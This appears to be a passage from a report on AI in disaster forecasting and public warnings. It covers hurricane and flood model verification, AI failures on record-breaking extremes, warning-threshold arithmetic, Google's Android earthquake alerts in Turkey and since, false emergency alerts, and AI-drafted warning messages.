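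An ensemble reduces the blurring, but it can only help warn the port if some members include the hurricane. A model trained on data without winds of 50 metres per second might not produce any such members.

### What forecasting centres run, and two hurricane seasons

ECMWF introduced AIFS Single, an AI forecasting model, in February 2025. It added an ensemble version in July, to run alongside its physics-based system, the IFS (ECMWF, 2025), and upgraded the AI and physics-based systems together the following May (ECMWF, 2026). The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced AI versions of its global model in December 2025, along with a hybrid ensemble that combines AI and physics-based forecasts. NOAA said the first version of its single-forecast AI model improved forecasts of hurricane tracks but made forecasts of hurricane intensity worse.

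Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on global weather history and 45 years of tropical cyclone records, according to Local10 News' *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The NHC, which is part of NOAA, first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. After the season, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the leading forecasts over the same Atlantic storms. The table gives their average errors, converted from nautical miles and knots.

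| Forecast | Track error, 1 day ahead | 3 days | 5 days | Wind error, 1 day ahead | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km | 17 km/h | 27 km/h | 38 km/h |
| Google DeepMind | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km | 17 km/h | 27 km/h | 41 km/h |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 70 km | 190 km | 323 km | 27 km/h | 55 km/h | 65 km/h |
| US global model (GFS), physics-based | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km | 24 km/h | 48 km/h | 60 km/h |
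| US regional hurricane model (HAFS-A), physics-based | 84 km | 198 km | 334 km | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 40 km/h |

In its first season, DeepMind's model had a three-day track error 18% smaller than that of the official forecast and about half that of the GFS. It did even better at long range in the eastern Pacific, where its five-day error was 162 km against 207 km for the NHC, although its wind forecasts there were somewhat worse than the NHC's. The five-day Atlantic averages are based on only 59 forecasts, and the model was not available for the first two storms. The official forecasters could also see DeepMind's output, so their results do not show how well people forecast without AI.

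Physics-based models can also fail badly. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025* quotes a meteorologist who put the GFS's average five-day track error for Hurricane Melissa at over 800 km, because the model kept forecasting a turn out to sea. Melissa struck Jamaica instead. An agency using only the GFS would have had a worse forecast than one using only AI.

The 2026 season was similar. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September, DeepMind's track forecasts were beating those of the NHC and every other publicly available model in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the NHC's but less accurate than those from a method that combines several models, according to Local10 News' *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, Hurricane Isaias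 came ashore near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how conventional models at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, so an emergency manager in Destin who believed the AI would have gained time.

DeepMind's record does not show how well other AI models perform, however. A week after Isaias, Lowry (2026) warned in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* about the differences between AI hurricane models. An agency should ask a supplier for results from the exact model it is offering.

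### Floods on rivers with few gauges

AI may help even more with floods, because most conventional river models need years of local measurements, but many of the places where floods do the most harm have few gauges. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024), Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google trained one neural network on thousands of rivers worldwide. The network learned how rain, snow and the features of a river's basin affect its flow, so it could apply what it learned on one river to another.

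To test the AI model on rivers without gauges, the team trained it without the measurements from some rivers, then used those measurements to score its forecasts. They compared it with the Global Flood Awareness System, a leading physics-based service that ECMWF runs for the European Union. The AI model's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as the older system's same-day estimates, or more reliable. The AI model was also about as accurate for floods that occur once in five years as the older system was for floods that occur every year.

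Five days is enough time to move people, livestock and supplies, so this is a large gain for a town that previously had no useful forecast. But a flood that comes every five years may stay within the embankments, and the test is weaker evidence about floods that come once a century. The rivers in the test also had gauges, although the model could not use their readings, and rivers without gauges may differ in ways nobody has measured. A village on such a river could begin to find out by putting a painted measuring post in the water and having someone write down the level every day.

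### Tests on storms and records that the models had not seen

Sun and colleagues tested whether AI can forecast something stronger than anything in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that was practical to retrain many times. They trained one version on all the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. For a second version, they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all the tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes. For a third version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong cyclones, so that they could separate the effect of missing storms from the effect of a smaller training set.

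They then tested all three versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, running 5,100 forecasts per version from each of two starting points. The versions trained on strong cyclones forecast the storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without them forecast pressures barely below 980 hectopascals, whereas Category 5 storms in these data are below 970. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

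This version forecast ordinary global weather and cyclone tracks about as well as the others did, so an agency that checked only those forecasts would have found nothing wrong.

The results were more hopeful when the team removed strong cyclones from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. The model could still forecast some Category 5 storms in that region, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in the other ocean. This suggests that a model can sometimes forecast an event that is new to one region if it has learned from similar events elsewhere. The experiment tested only one fairly early model that gives a single forecast, so it shows how AI can fail but not how often current systems do.

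Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at real records. They counted a reading as a record if it went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Each grid cell counts separately, so one heatwave can produce thousands of records, and the number of independent events is much smaller.

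In a comparison of three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, the AI models were generally better across all weather. For record-breaking weather, HRES was better at almost all lead times, especially in forecasts of a few days or less. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in line with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the highest value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

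### The replies, and what newer models can do

Two replies question the comparison. The first objection is that Zhang and colleagues calculated their main scores using only the times when a record occurred. This favours a model that forecasts extremes too often, because its false alarms do not count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran other checks that counted false alarms, and HRES still performed better.

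In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same three AI models. They turned each forecast into probabilities, using what had usually happened after similar forecasts, and then scored every case with a version of the CRPS that counts only the extreme part of the range. By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time they examined.

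The two results are compatible. An AI model may forecast 38°C whenever the temperature is about to reach 42°C. The forecast is wrong by four degrees, but it is still useful to someone who knows about this pattern and can correct for it. Biegert and colleagues measured how useful forecasts could be after such a correction. They fitted the correction to the same year they scored, so they measured potential usefulness. A duty officer who compares the uncorrected 38°C with a warning threshold of 40°C gets none of this benefit.

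The second objection is that GraphCast and similar models are built to forecast the mean, like the 18 metres per second for the port, while HRES forecasts one physically possible course of the weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares ensembles with ensembles. It tests operational versions of two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against the IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead of whether a record would occur, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's score by 24% and GenCast by 21%.

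Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. Twelve hours before London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, the forecasts from all the IFS members were still too cool.

Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records. For heat, at least, this evidence suggests that they have no more trouble than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (IFS). But the AI ensembles' advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues first used ECMWF's operational analysis. When they used ERA5 instead, the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed, because the two datasets often disagree about where records fell. Against temperatures measured at 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, but 50–52% of the station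 records were still hotter than every AI ensemble member had forecast, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

A simple statistical correction for the IFS's past errors also closed much of the gap with the AI models. It cut the share of records above every ensemble member, on the original measure, to 9–16%, about the same as for AI. However, the corrected forecasts predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred, and the AI models still scored better overall. An agency that cannot change its model can still improve its forecasts considerably by correcting them for past errors.

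*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast cyclone locations better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. But FGN tended to make peak winds too weak, and the spread of its ensemble was not a reliable guide to the uncertainty. The IFS's peak winds were closer to the reference. In the NHC's figures, DeepMind's hurricane model forecast intensity much better than FGN did, perhaps because it was also trained on records of the actual strength of past storms.

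AI models can also have trouble with unusual storm tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Pangu-Weather is an older model, and newer ones may not share this weakness, so they should be tested on such storms.

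### How a good record can mislead a forecaster

Suppose a flood service compares two models over 1,000 days, ten of which had dangerous floods. The old model is wrong by 20 cm on ordinary days and 30 cm on the dangerous ones, an average error of 20.1 cm. The new model is wrong by 15 cm on ordinary days but underestimates the dangerous peaks by a metre. Its average error is 15.85 cm, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 21% more accurate. If the service bought it, it would miss the dangerous floods, and officers made complacent by good forecasts on ordinary days might take a while to notice the problem.

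An officer who doubts an AI forecast may check two other AI models and feel reassured when all three agree. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same ERA5 data. Three AI forecasts of a harmless peak may therefore be little stronger evidence than one. Forecasts made without AI can also share an error. Before the London heat record, fifty members of the IFS ensemble agreed with one another, and all predicted temperatures that were too low.

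### Testing on past events and planning for disagreement

The first check is a hindcast, which runs the model on past dates using only the information available at the time. The dates must be later than the model's training data. A flood from 2012 is a poor test of a model trained on data from 1979–2017, because the training data may include that flood.

The agency should score the rare events separately, but keep ordinary days in the test to count false alarms. One useful measure is the critical success index, which the NHC applies to storms that strengthen rapidly. It divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. Suppose a river flooded twelve times in the test period. The AI model caught eight floods, missed four and raised four false alarms, which gives 8/16, or 0.5. The physics-based model caught nine, missed three and raised twelve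 false alarms, which gives 9/24, or 0.375. The AI model scores higher, but the agency should also check which floods it missed, because the index counts all floods equally and missing the two highest would matter most.

Because extreme events are rare, a model can be tested on only a few, and a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that misses a quarter of extreme floods on average still has a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). The agency can add events from similar rivers elsewhere, and Sun and colleagues' result on neighbouring oceans gives some reason to trust this approach.

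An agency can also test its forecasting on invented extreme events. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. There are no observations to score a forecast of an invented storm against, but the agency can check whether its AI and physics-based models agree about the storm, and whether its staff know what to do if the models disagree.

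The second check is to keep a physics-based forecast alongside the AI one, as Zhang and colleagues recommend and ECMWF and the NHC already do. A local flood service can do this without a supercomputer by running a conventional river model on the published forecasts of a national or European centre. The two forecasts should appear on the same screen, with the time of each run, because an officer on a busy night will not look for the second one.

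Finally, the agency decides in advance what to do when the forecasts disagree. Without a rule, a tired officer can pick whichever forecast means less work. A rule that always favours one kind of model would have failed for either Isaias or some of the record heat. The table shows a possible rule for the river town, with illustrative percentages. The agency decides separately when a forecast should lead to a public warning.

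| AI and physics-based forecasts of overtopping | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Both below 10% | Continues the normal checks |
| More than 20 percentage points apart | Phones someone at the river, alerts a second forecaster and moves buses to the edge of town; plans for the higher figure until a gauge or witness settles the matter |
| Both low, but the expected rainfall is beyond anything in the training data | Treats it as a disagreement, because both may be wrong |
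| Both high | Starts the decision on whether to warn |

The third row matters most for AI. A model's output may not show that it is forecasting conditions outside its training data, and the output of the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones did not. But the agency can easily find the highest rainfall in the training data for each river basin and have ordinary software flag any forecast above it. An AI rainfall forecast may itself be too low, so the software should also check the physics-based forecast and the rain gauges.

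The size of the gap determines how much work the rule creates, which the agency can estimate by replaying past winters. If a gap of 20 points occurs on 2% of nights for each river, a service with thirty rivers will have about four disagreements a week, which is manageable. But one large storm might cause twenty-five on the same evening, when the officer has time for only eighteen phone calls. The agency should therefore replay its worst nights to set the gap and the number of people on call.

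## Setting the point at which a warning goes out

An agency's warning threshold is how likely or severe a forecast event has to look before the agency warns the public. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed events, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both, the agency needs a better forecast or more evidence.

### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

Suppose a river floods dangerously on one day in 1,000. A detector catches 95% of the floods and gives a false alarm on 1% of the days without one. Over 10,000 days, it catches 9.5 of the ten floods on average and gives a false alarm on about 100 of the other 9,990 days. Only about 9% of its roughly 109 warnings are correct.

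The detector is reasonably good, but quiet days outnumber floods by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on quiet days produces more false warnings than correct ones. In general, the share of warnings that are correct is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *h* is the share of events that the detector catches and *f* is the share of quiet days with a false alarm.

The table shows how the same detector might perform over the same 10,000 days at three thresholds. The middle row is the case above, and the other two are illustrative.

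| Threshold | Floods caught | Quiet days with a false alarm | Correct warnings | False alarms | Missed floods | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 500 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 9% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 3 | 41% |

A supplier's test can hide this problem. If the supplier tests it on 1,000 flood days and 1,000 quiet days, the detector gives 950 correct warnings and 10 false ones, so 99% of its warnings are right. In a valley that floods on one day in twenty, 83% would be right. An agency therefore has to recalculate this percentage using how often its own river floods.

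Checking alarms against a second piece of evidence can greatly reduce false warnings. Suppose the officer phones a farmer by the river before warning anyone, and the farmer confirms 90% of the real floods and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. Of the 109 alarms, the farmer would confirm about 8.6 correct ones and 5 false ones, so 63% of the warnings sent out would be right. The officer would, however, miss about one more flood in 10,000 days. This calculation assumes that the farmer's evidence is independent of the detector's.

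### The cost-loss rule

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what a warning costs and what it saves. Forecasters have a simple rule for comparing the two. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a warning, *L* the loss that acting would avoid if the event happens, and *p* the probability of the event. Acting costs *C* whether or not the event happens, while doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

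If an evacuation costs €200,000 and would avoid €5 million of losses in a flood, the threshold probability for evacuating is 0.2/5, or 4%. An officer who follows the rule will evacuate the town on a 5% chance of flooding, and nineteen times out of twenty no flood will come. Over many years this costs less than waiting for a higher probability, though it may look like incompetence to the residents.

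The detector's middle setting is the wrong one here, even though 9% of its warnings are correct, which is more than 4%. The totals over 10,000 days show this by adding the cost of every evacuation to the avoidable losses from every missed flood.

| Threshold | Total cost if acting avoids €5 million per flood | Total cost if acting avoids €20 million per flood |
|---|---|---|
| Never warn | €50 million | €200 million |
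| High | €18 million | €63 million |
| Middle | €24 million | €32 million |
| Low | €102 million | €104 million |

The 9% is an average over strong and weak warnings. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 2.5 correct warnings and about 90 false ones, so fewer than 3% of the *added* warnings are correct. That is below the 4% needed in the first column but well above the 1% needed in the second. At the low threshold, the town in the first column would do better with no warnings.

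Different actions can have different thresholds. Moving buses to the edge of town costs much less than evacuating the town, so an officer can justify moving them at a much lower probability of disaster, provided the head start would be useful.

The rule leaves out several things that matter in a disaster:

- Someone has to put a price on deaths, or else leave them out of *L*, which is worse.
- The people who bear the cost may not be the people who benefit. A shopkeeper on the hill loses a day's trade so that families by the river can get out.
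- Acting can injure people. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, cite early reports that at least 359 people were hurt in Istanbul in an earthquake in April 2025, mostly through panic. Nobody has shown that alerts caused the panic, but a warning that sends people running down stairs has a cost of this kind.
- The officer can often wait for the next forecast, which will be more accurate but will leave less time.
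- The probability has to be right. If the river floods on a tenth of the days when a model gives a 2% chance, the rule will tell the officer to stay put when the town should leave. AI weather models that underestimate record-breaking events could cause exactly this error.

The rule also treats each warning as a separate decision, so it doesn't account for how a false alarm affects people's response to later warnings.

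### How Android phones detect an earthquake

Thresholds are hard to set for earthquake alerts, because waiting even a few seconds for better evidence can use up all the warning time. Nobody can predict earthquakes, so these systems can only detect them after the ground has begun to move. An earthquake sends out fast, weaker waves (P-waves), followed by slower, more damaging ones (S-waves). The damaging waves travel at about 3 to 3.5 km per second, according to Simon (2026), in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, so a town 100 km away has roughly half a minute before they arrive. If the system needs ten seconds to recognise the earthquake, people in that town get about twenty seconds of warning, and people 20 km away get none.

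Google's Android Earthquake Alerts detects earthquakes using phones that are plugged in and lying still. When a phone's accelerometer, which measures movement, registers a sudden shake, the phone sends the readings and a rough location to Google's servers. A single phone may shake because somebody bumped the table, so software on the servers compares many phones and declares an earthquake only if the shaking spreads from phone to phone as seismic waves would.

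The software then estimates the earthquake's location, its magnitude, or size, and how strong the shaking will be in each place. If the estimated magnitude is above 4.5, Google sends two kinds of alert. "Be Aware" goes to areas where the software predicts weak shaking and looks like an ordinary notification. "Take Action" goes to areas where it predicts moderate or stronger shaking. This alert fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even on a phone set to Do Not Disturb.

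*Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), a summary by one of Google's engineers, describes the trade-off in estimating an earthquake's magnitude. If the estimate is too low, people in danger may get no warning, and if it is too high, Google sends false alarms that erode trust. Waiting improves the estimate but gives people in danger fewer seconds of warning.

### What went wrong in Turkey

At 04:17 on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey. The system detected it but estimated its magnitude at only 4.5 to 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released at least 20,000 times as much energy as the estimate implied.

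The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports the consequences. Ten million people within about 160 km of the epicentre could have received a Take Action alert, some of them 35 seconds before the shaking, but Google sent 469. About half a million people got the weaker Be Aware alert, which would not have woken anyone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb. The system also underestimated a second earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, about nine hours later, for which Google sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts. More than 55,000 people died in the two earthquakes, many of them in buildings that collapsed while they slept.

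A lower threshold would not have fixed the first warning. Even if Google had sent Take Action to everyone who got Be Aware, it would have reached about half a million people, a twentieth of those who could have received it. The estimate was so low that the area of expected shaking was much too small at either level.

The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists the three causes Google gave. The software analysed too short a stretch of data to register the earthquake's full strength. Too many phones supplied noisy readings. The weaker alerts made phones vibrate, which disturbed the sensors measuring the earthquake.

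Large earthquakes are difficult for every such system, because the warning has to go out before the earthquake has finished growing. The fault in Turkey took almost 80 seconds to break along 350 km. But a much smaller phone network did better that morning. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) describes how the Earthquake Network, an app that people choose to install, detected the earthquake from 20 phones and sent out its alert about 13 seconds after the rupture began. The alert warned of strong shaking for 382 users within 141 km, some of whom had up to 58 seconds' notice. The app sets its warning distances from the strength of the first few seconds of shaking, without waiting for the final magnitude, so it can get the level wrong for people far away. In Antakya, where the shaking was among the worst, users had about a minute's notice,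 but the message warned only of moderate shaking.

The app then missed the second earthquake because its servers were overloaded, a failure that no change to the warning threshold would have prevented. The number of Turkish users had jumped from 33,000 to 225,000 within hours.

Google's researchers later changed their algorithm and tested it on a replay of the first earthquake. The revised version generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts, which shows that the phones had supplied enough information for a proper warning. The test is weaker evidence of how the system will perform in the next large earthquake, because the researchers had revised the software after studying this one. A replay of one real earthquake also cannot show whether the new version sends more false alarms.

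### A two-year wait for the explanation

The public learned most of this only in July 2025, when Google's researchers published it in the journal *Science*. In 2023 a BBC team visited three cities in the earthquake zone and spoke to hundreds of people, but found no one who had received a warning. According to bne IntelliNews, Google told the BBC at the time that it had alerted millions of people before the first earthquake and that the system had "performed well". The later figure for that earthquake was half a million people, nearly all of whom received the weaker alert. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC that it was frustrating to wait so long for an account of a failure in which people died.

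The failure of Google's system probably made little difference to the number of deaths that night, compared with having no system. Turkey had no national public warning system, so most people would have had no alert without Google either, and people asleep at 04:17 were not taking a silent phone as a sign that they were safe. A working system, however, might have saved a great many people.

The system could also do indirect harm if governments relied on it instead of building their own. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, asked whether some places would decide that "Google's doing it, so we don't have to". Google describes its system as a supplement to national ones. But a ministry that believed the 2023 statements would have had less reason to pay for its own seismic stations, and for more than two years it could not have known how well Google's system had worked.

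### Whether the system counts as AI

The 2023 system is AI only in a loose sense, if at all, so "automated warning system" is a safer description. According to The Decoder, it relied on classic signal-processing rules, to which Google has since begun adding AI forecasting models. In signal-processing rules of this kind, engineers decide which features of a signal matter and write the formulas themselves. The European Union's AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

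The case still matters to an agency considering AI, because AI models can also underestimate the largest events, and people depend on an alert in the same way whatever software produced it.

### The system's record since 2023

The figures from the *Science* paper are mostly good. Stogaitis reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years, making the estimates about as accurate as those of established seismic networks. By July 2025 the system had detected more than 18,000 earthquakes, and Google had sent 790 million alerts for over 2,000 of them. False alarms appear to be rare. In *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system*, Timmer (2025) reports three in roughly 1,300 alerted events.

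The alerts' timing is less impressive. In the paper's user survey, 36% received the alert before they felt shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*.

The median error in magnitude, like a flood model's average error, is a poor guide to the error in rare large events. The magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025 is a useful test, and Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, studied it. The system detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds, and Google alerted more than 16 million users. The Be Aware alerts covered 90% of the people who should have had them, with a median warning of 56 seconds. Only about 1% of the people they covered had no shaking to expect. These percentages count all residents of each area, including those without an Android phone.

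About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, but Take Action alerts, the top level, covered only 117,000 of them, or about 1%. Those alerts came 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had arrived. The software's final magnitude estimate, 6.04, was only slightly too low, but it made the alert area too small. The earthquake struck at lunchtime, when people could notice an ordinary notification. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night the Be Aware alerts would mostly have failed to wake people.

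In June 2026, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela and killed more than 2,000 people. Google sent 11.4 million alerts, of which 1.4 million were at the top level, Take Action. That is about 3,000 times as many Take Action alerts as it sent for the first earthquake in Turkey. This is clearly an improvement, but nobody can work out how many people the system missed without knowing how many should have had a Take Action alert. Simon's estimate that it saved "perhaps several hundred people" is rough. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mousavi calls videos on social media some of the most robust evidence that the system worked. Those videos come from people who got an alert and survived to post them, so they are weak evidence about people who got none.

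### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

At about 2 a.m. on 14 February 2025, in the best-known false Google alert, phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro warned of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake off the coast of Brazil. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) confirmed that seismic networks had recorded nothing. Google apologised and temporarily switched off its alerts in Brazil, according to Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure*. This stopped the false alarms, but it also meant the system could not warn of a real earthquake while the alerts were off. Strong earthquakes are rare in Brazil, so any given alert is more likely to be false there than in Turkey.

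Many officials fear that people who have lived through several false alarms will ignore the real warning. The evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is mixed, and the strongest support comes from American tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different shares of false alarms between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. But the study did not observe whether people took shelter, and the areas may have differed in ways its statistics did not capture.

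Surveys of residents give less cause for concern about false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people there took protective action. Residents had little idea what the rate was and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied the Carolinas after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran led to evacuation orders within two months of each other. They found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people left. Both studies rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour, which may make them seem more prudent than they were.

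*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) may help explain the disagreement. In its experiment, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer aid. They made worse decisions when the aid's false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference, and giving participants the probability of frost helped more.

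Google's surveys had similar results, though they include only people who chose to answer. Stogaitis reports that 79% of people who received an alert but felt no shaking still found it very helpful. In Mousavi and colleagues' survey, people who had felt no shaking were more likely than others to say they would trust the next alert less, but 1,022 of them said it made no difference to their trust, compared with 398 who said they would trust the next one less. Late alerts reduced trust more, and most of the people who lost trust had received theirs after the shaking. If an agency raises its threshold to protect its credibility, its warnings could therefore come too late and make people trust it less.

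A duty officer may see twenty false alarms in a shift, while a resident may hear two in a year. The research linking false alarms to disuse also comes largely from people who operate machines, so it makes sense to worry more about false alarms on the control-room screen than about an occasional unnecessary evacuation. The agency can track the public's response by counting how many people leave after each order. If a quarter of the town stops responding, an evacuation that used to avoid €5 million of losses will avoid only €3.75 million, and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 4% to 5.3%.

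### False alerts in Hawaii and the United Arab Emirates

A threshold governs only alerts that start with a forecast or a detector, and people can also send alerts by mistake. On 13 January 2018, during a drill, phones and broadcasters across Hawaii carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". According to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony to the US Senate by an official of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the night supervisor mentioned the exercise to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor thought the night shift would run it, so nobody was supervising. The recording that began the exercise included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also the text of a real alert. One employee mistook the drill for a real attack and sent the warning.

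That employee was the only person who believed the attack was real, so a rule requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert. The state's emergency agency had no such rule, and its checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to announce the error on social media and 38 to send a correction through the same channels as the warning. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* notes that Hawaii's own report also blamed poor software design.

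The United Arab Emirates had a similar failure on 26 June 2026, when residents of Abu Dhabi and Dubai received a false warning of a missile attack. An all-clear followed minutes later, and then a third message told people to disregard the first (Mishra, 2026, *UAE Says Technical Glitch Triggered False Missile Warning, Apologises For Emergency Alert*). The all-clear implied that a real danger had passed, so anyone who missed the third message was still misinformed. The national emergency authority apologised and blamed a technical fault in the early warning system (Lacsina, *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction*), but it did not explain what the fault was.

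An agency comparing an AI warning system with its present one should count errors like these for both, because a new detector will not fix a confusing drill script or a faulty transmitter. The FCC's remedies were to separate the test system from the live one, require two people to check any alert that will reach a large part of the population, and send corrections through the same channels as the alert. A flood service with three hours' notice can take two minutes for another officer to read the message, but an earthquake system that has to send its first alert within six seconds has no time for this check.

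## Writing warnings and answering the public with AI

Once an agency decides to warn people, someone has to write the message, usually in a few minutes while other work waits. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a clear paragraph in seconds and translate it into many languages. People in danger also ask chatbots what to do, and the agency doesn't control most of the answers.

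### Why many official alerts are poor

*Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025), a sociologist's testimony to the US Congress, lists five things every warning needs: who sent it, what the hazard is and what it can do, where it will strike, when, and how people can protect themselves. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,080 of the messages that American officials sent to phones between 2012 and 2022 and found that only 8.5% contained all five.

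Many alerts are also full of jargon. Sutton found that a significant share of people could not tell an "evacuation warning", which means prepare to leave, from an "evacuation order", which means leave now. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* (Snair, Miller and Erwin) gives an example from a simulated chemical leak: "All persons in ERZ must initiate SIP protocols immediately." "SIP" stands for "shelter in place", which means go indoors and stay there.

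Officials get little training in writing alerts. To join the US national alert system, an agency needs one employee to take a two-hour online course and one to show that they can send a test message. Other employees with access to the system do not have to do either. During a disaster, staff may also have to write a 90-character version of the same alert, a 360-character version, and versions for broadcasters and social media.

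Not all of this requires AI. A form with five required fields would catch a missing location, and Sutton recommends that alert software prompt officials for each element. Sutton's team built such a tool and trained more than 500 emergency managers to use it. By the team's own measurements, the managers' knowledge and skills improved significantly. AI is more useful for replacing jargon, shortening a message to 90 characters and translating it. It will do little for late warnings unless writing caused the delay. If an agency takes two hours to decide whether to warn and five minutes to write the alert, faster writing can save at most five minutes.

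### How AI-written messages compare

Few studies directly compare AI-generated emergency messages with human-written ones. Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, describes a study in which researchers ran AI-generated and human-written advertisements about emergency preparedness on Facebook. They chose February 2025 because freezing weather was likely, and compared clicks, comments and likes. The AI advertisements made viewers more concerned, while the human-written ones made them feel safer. The researchers recognised that an emergency message might be less effective if it makes people feel safe. But clicks and likes do not measure whether anyone prepared for the cold, and writing an advertisement weeks ahead is easier than writing an alert about a river that is already rising.

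Errors in AI-drafted warnings are likely to be in the advice on what to do. *CrisiText* (2025), which describes a collection of warning messages for training language models, reports that models trained without official safety guidance learned to describe the threat but had trouble giving accurate advice. The description can come from the report of the event, but the advice depends on knowing, for example, that people should stay indoors during one kind of chemical leak and leave during another.

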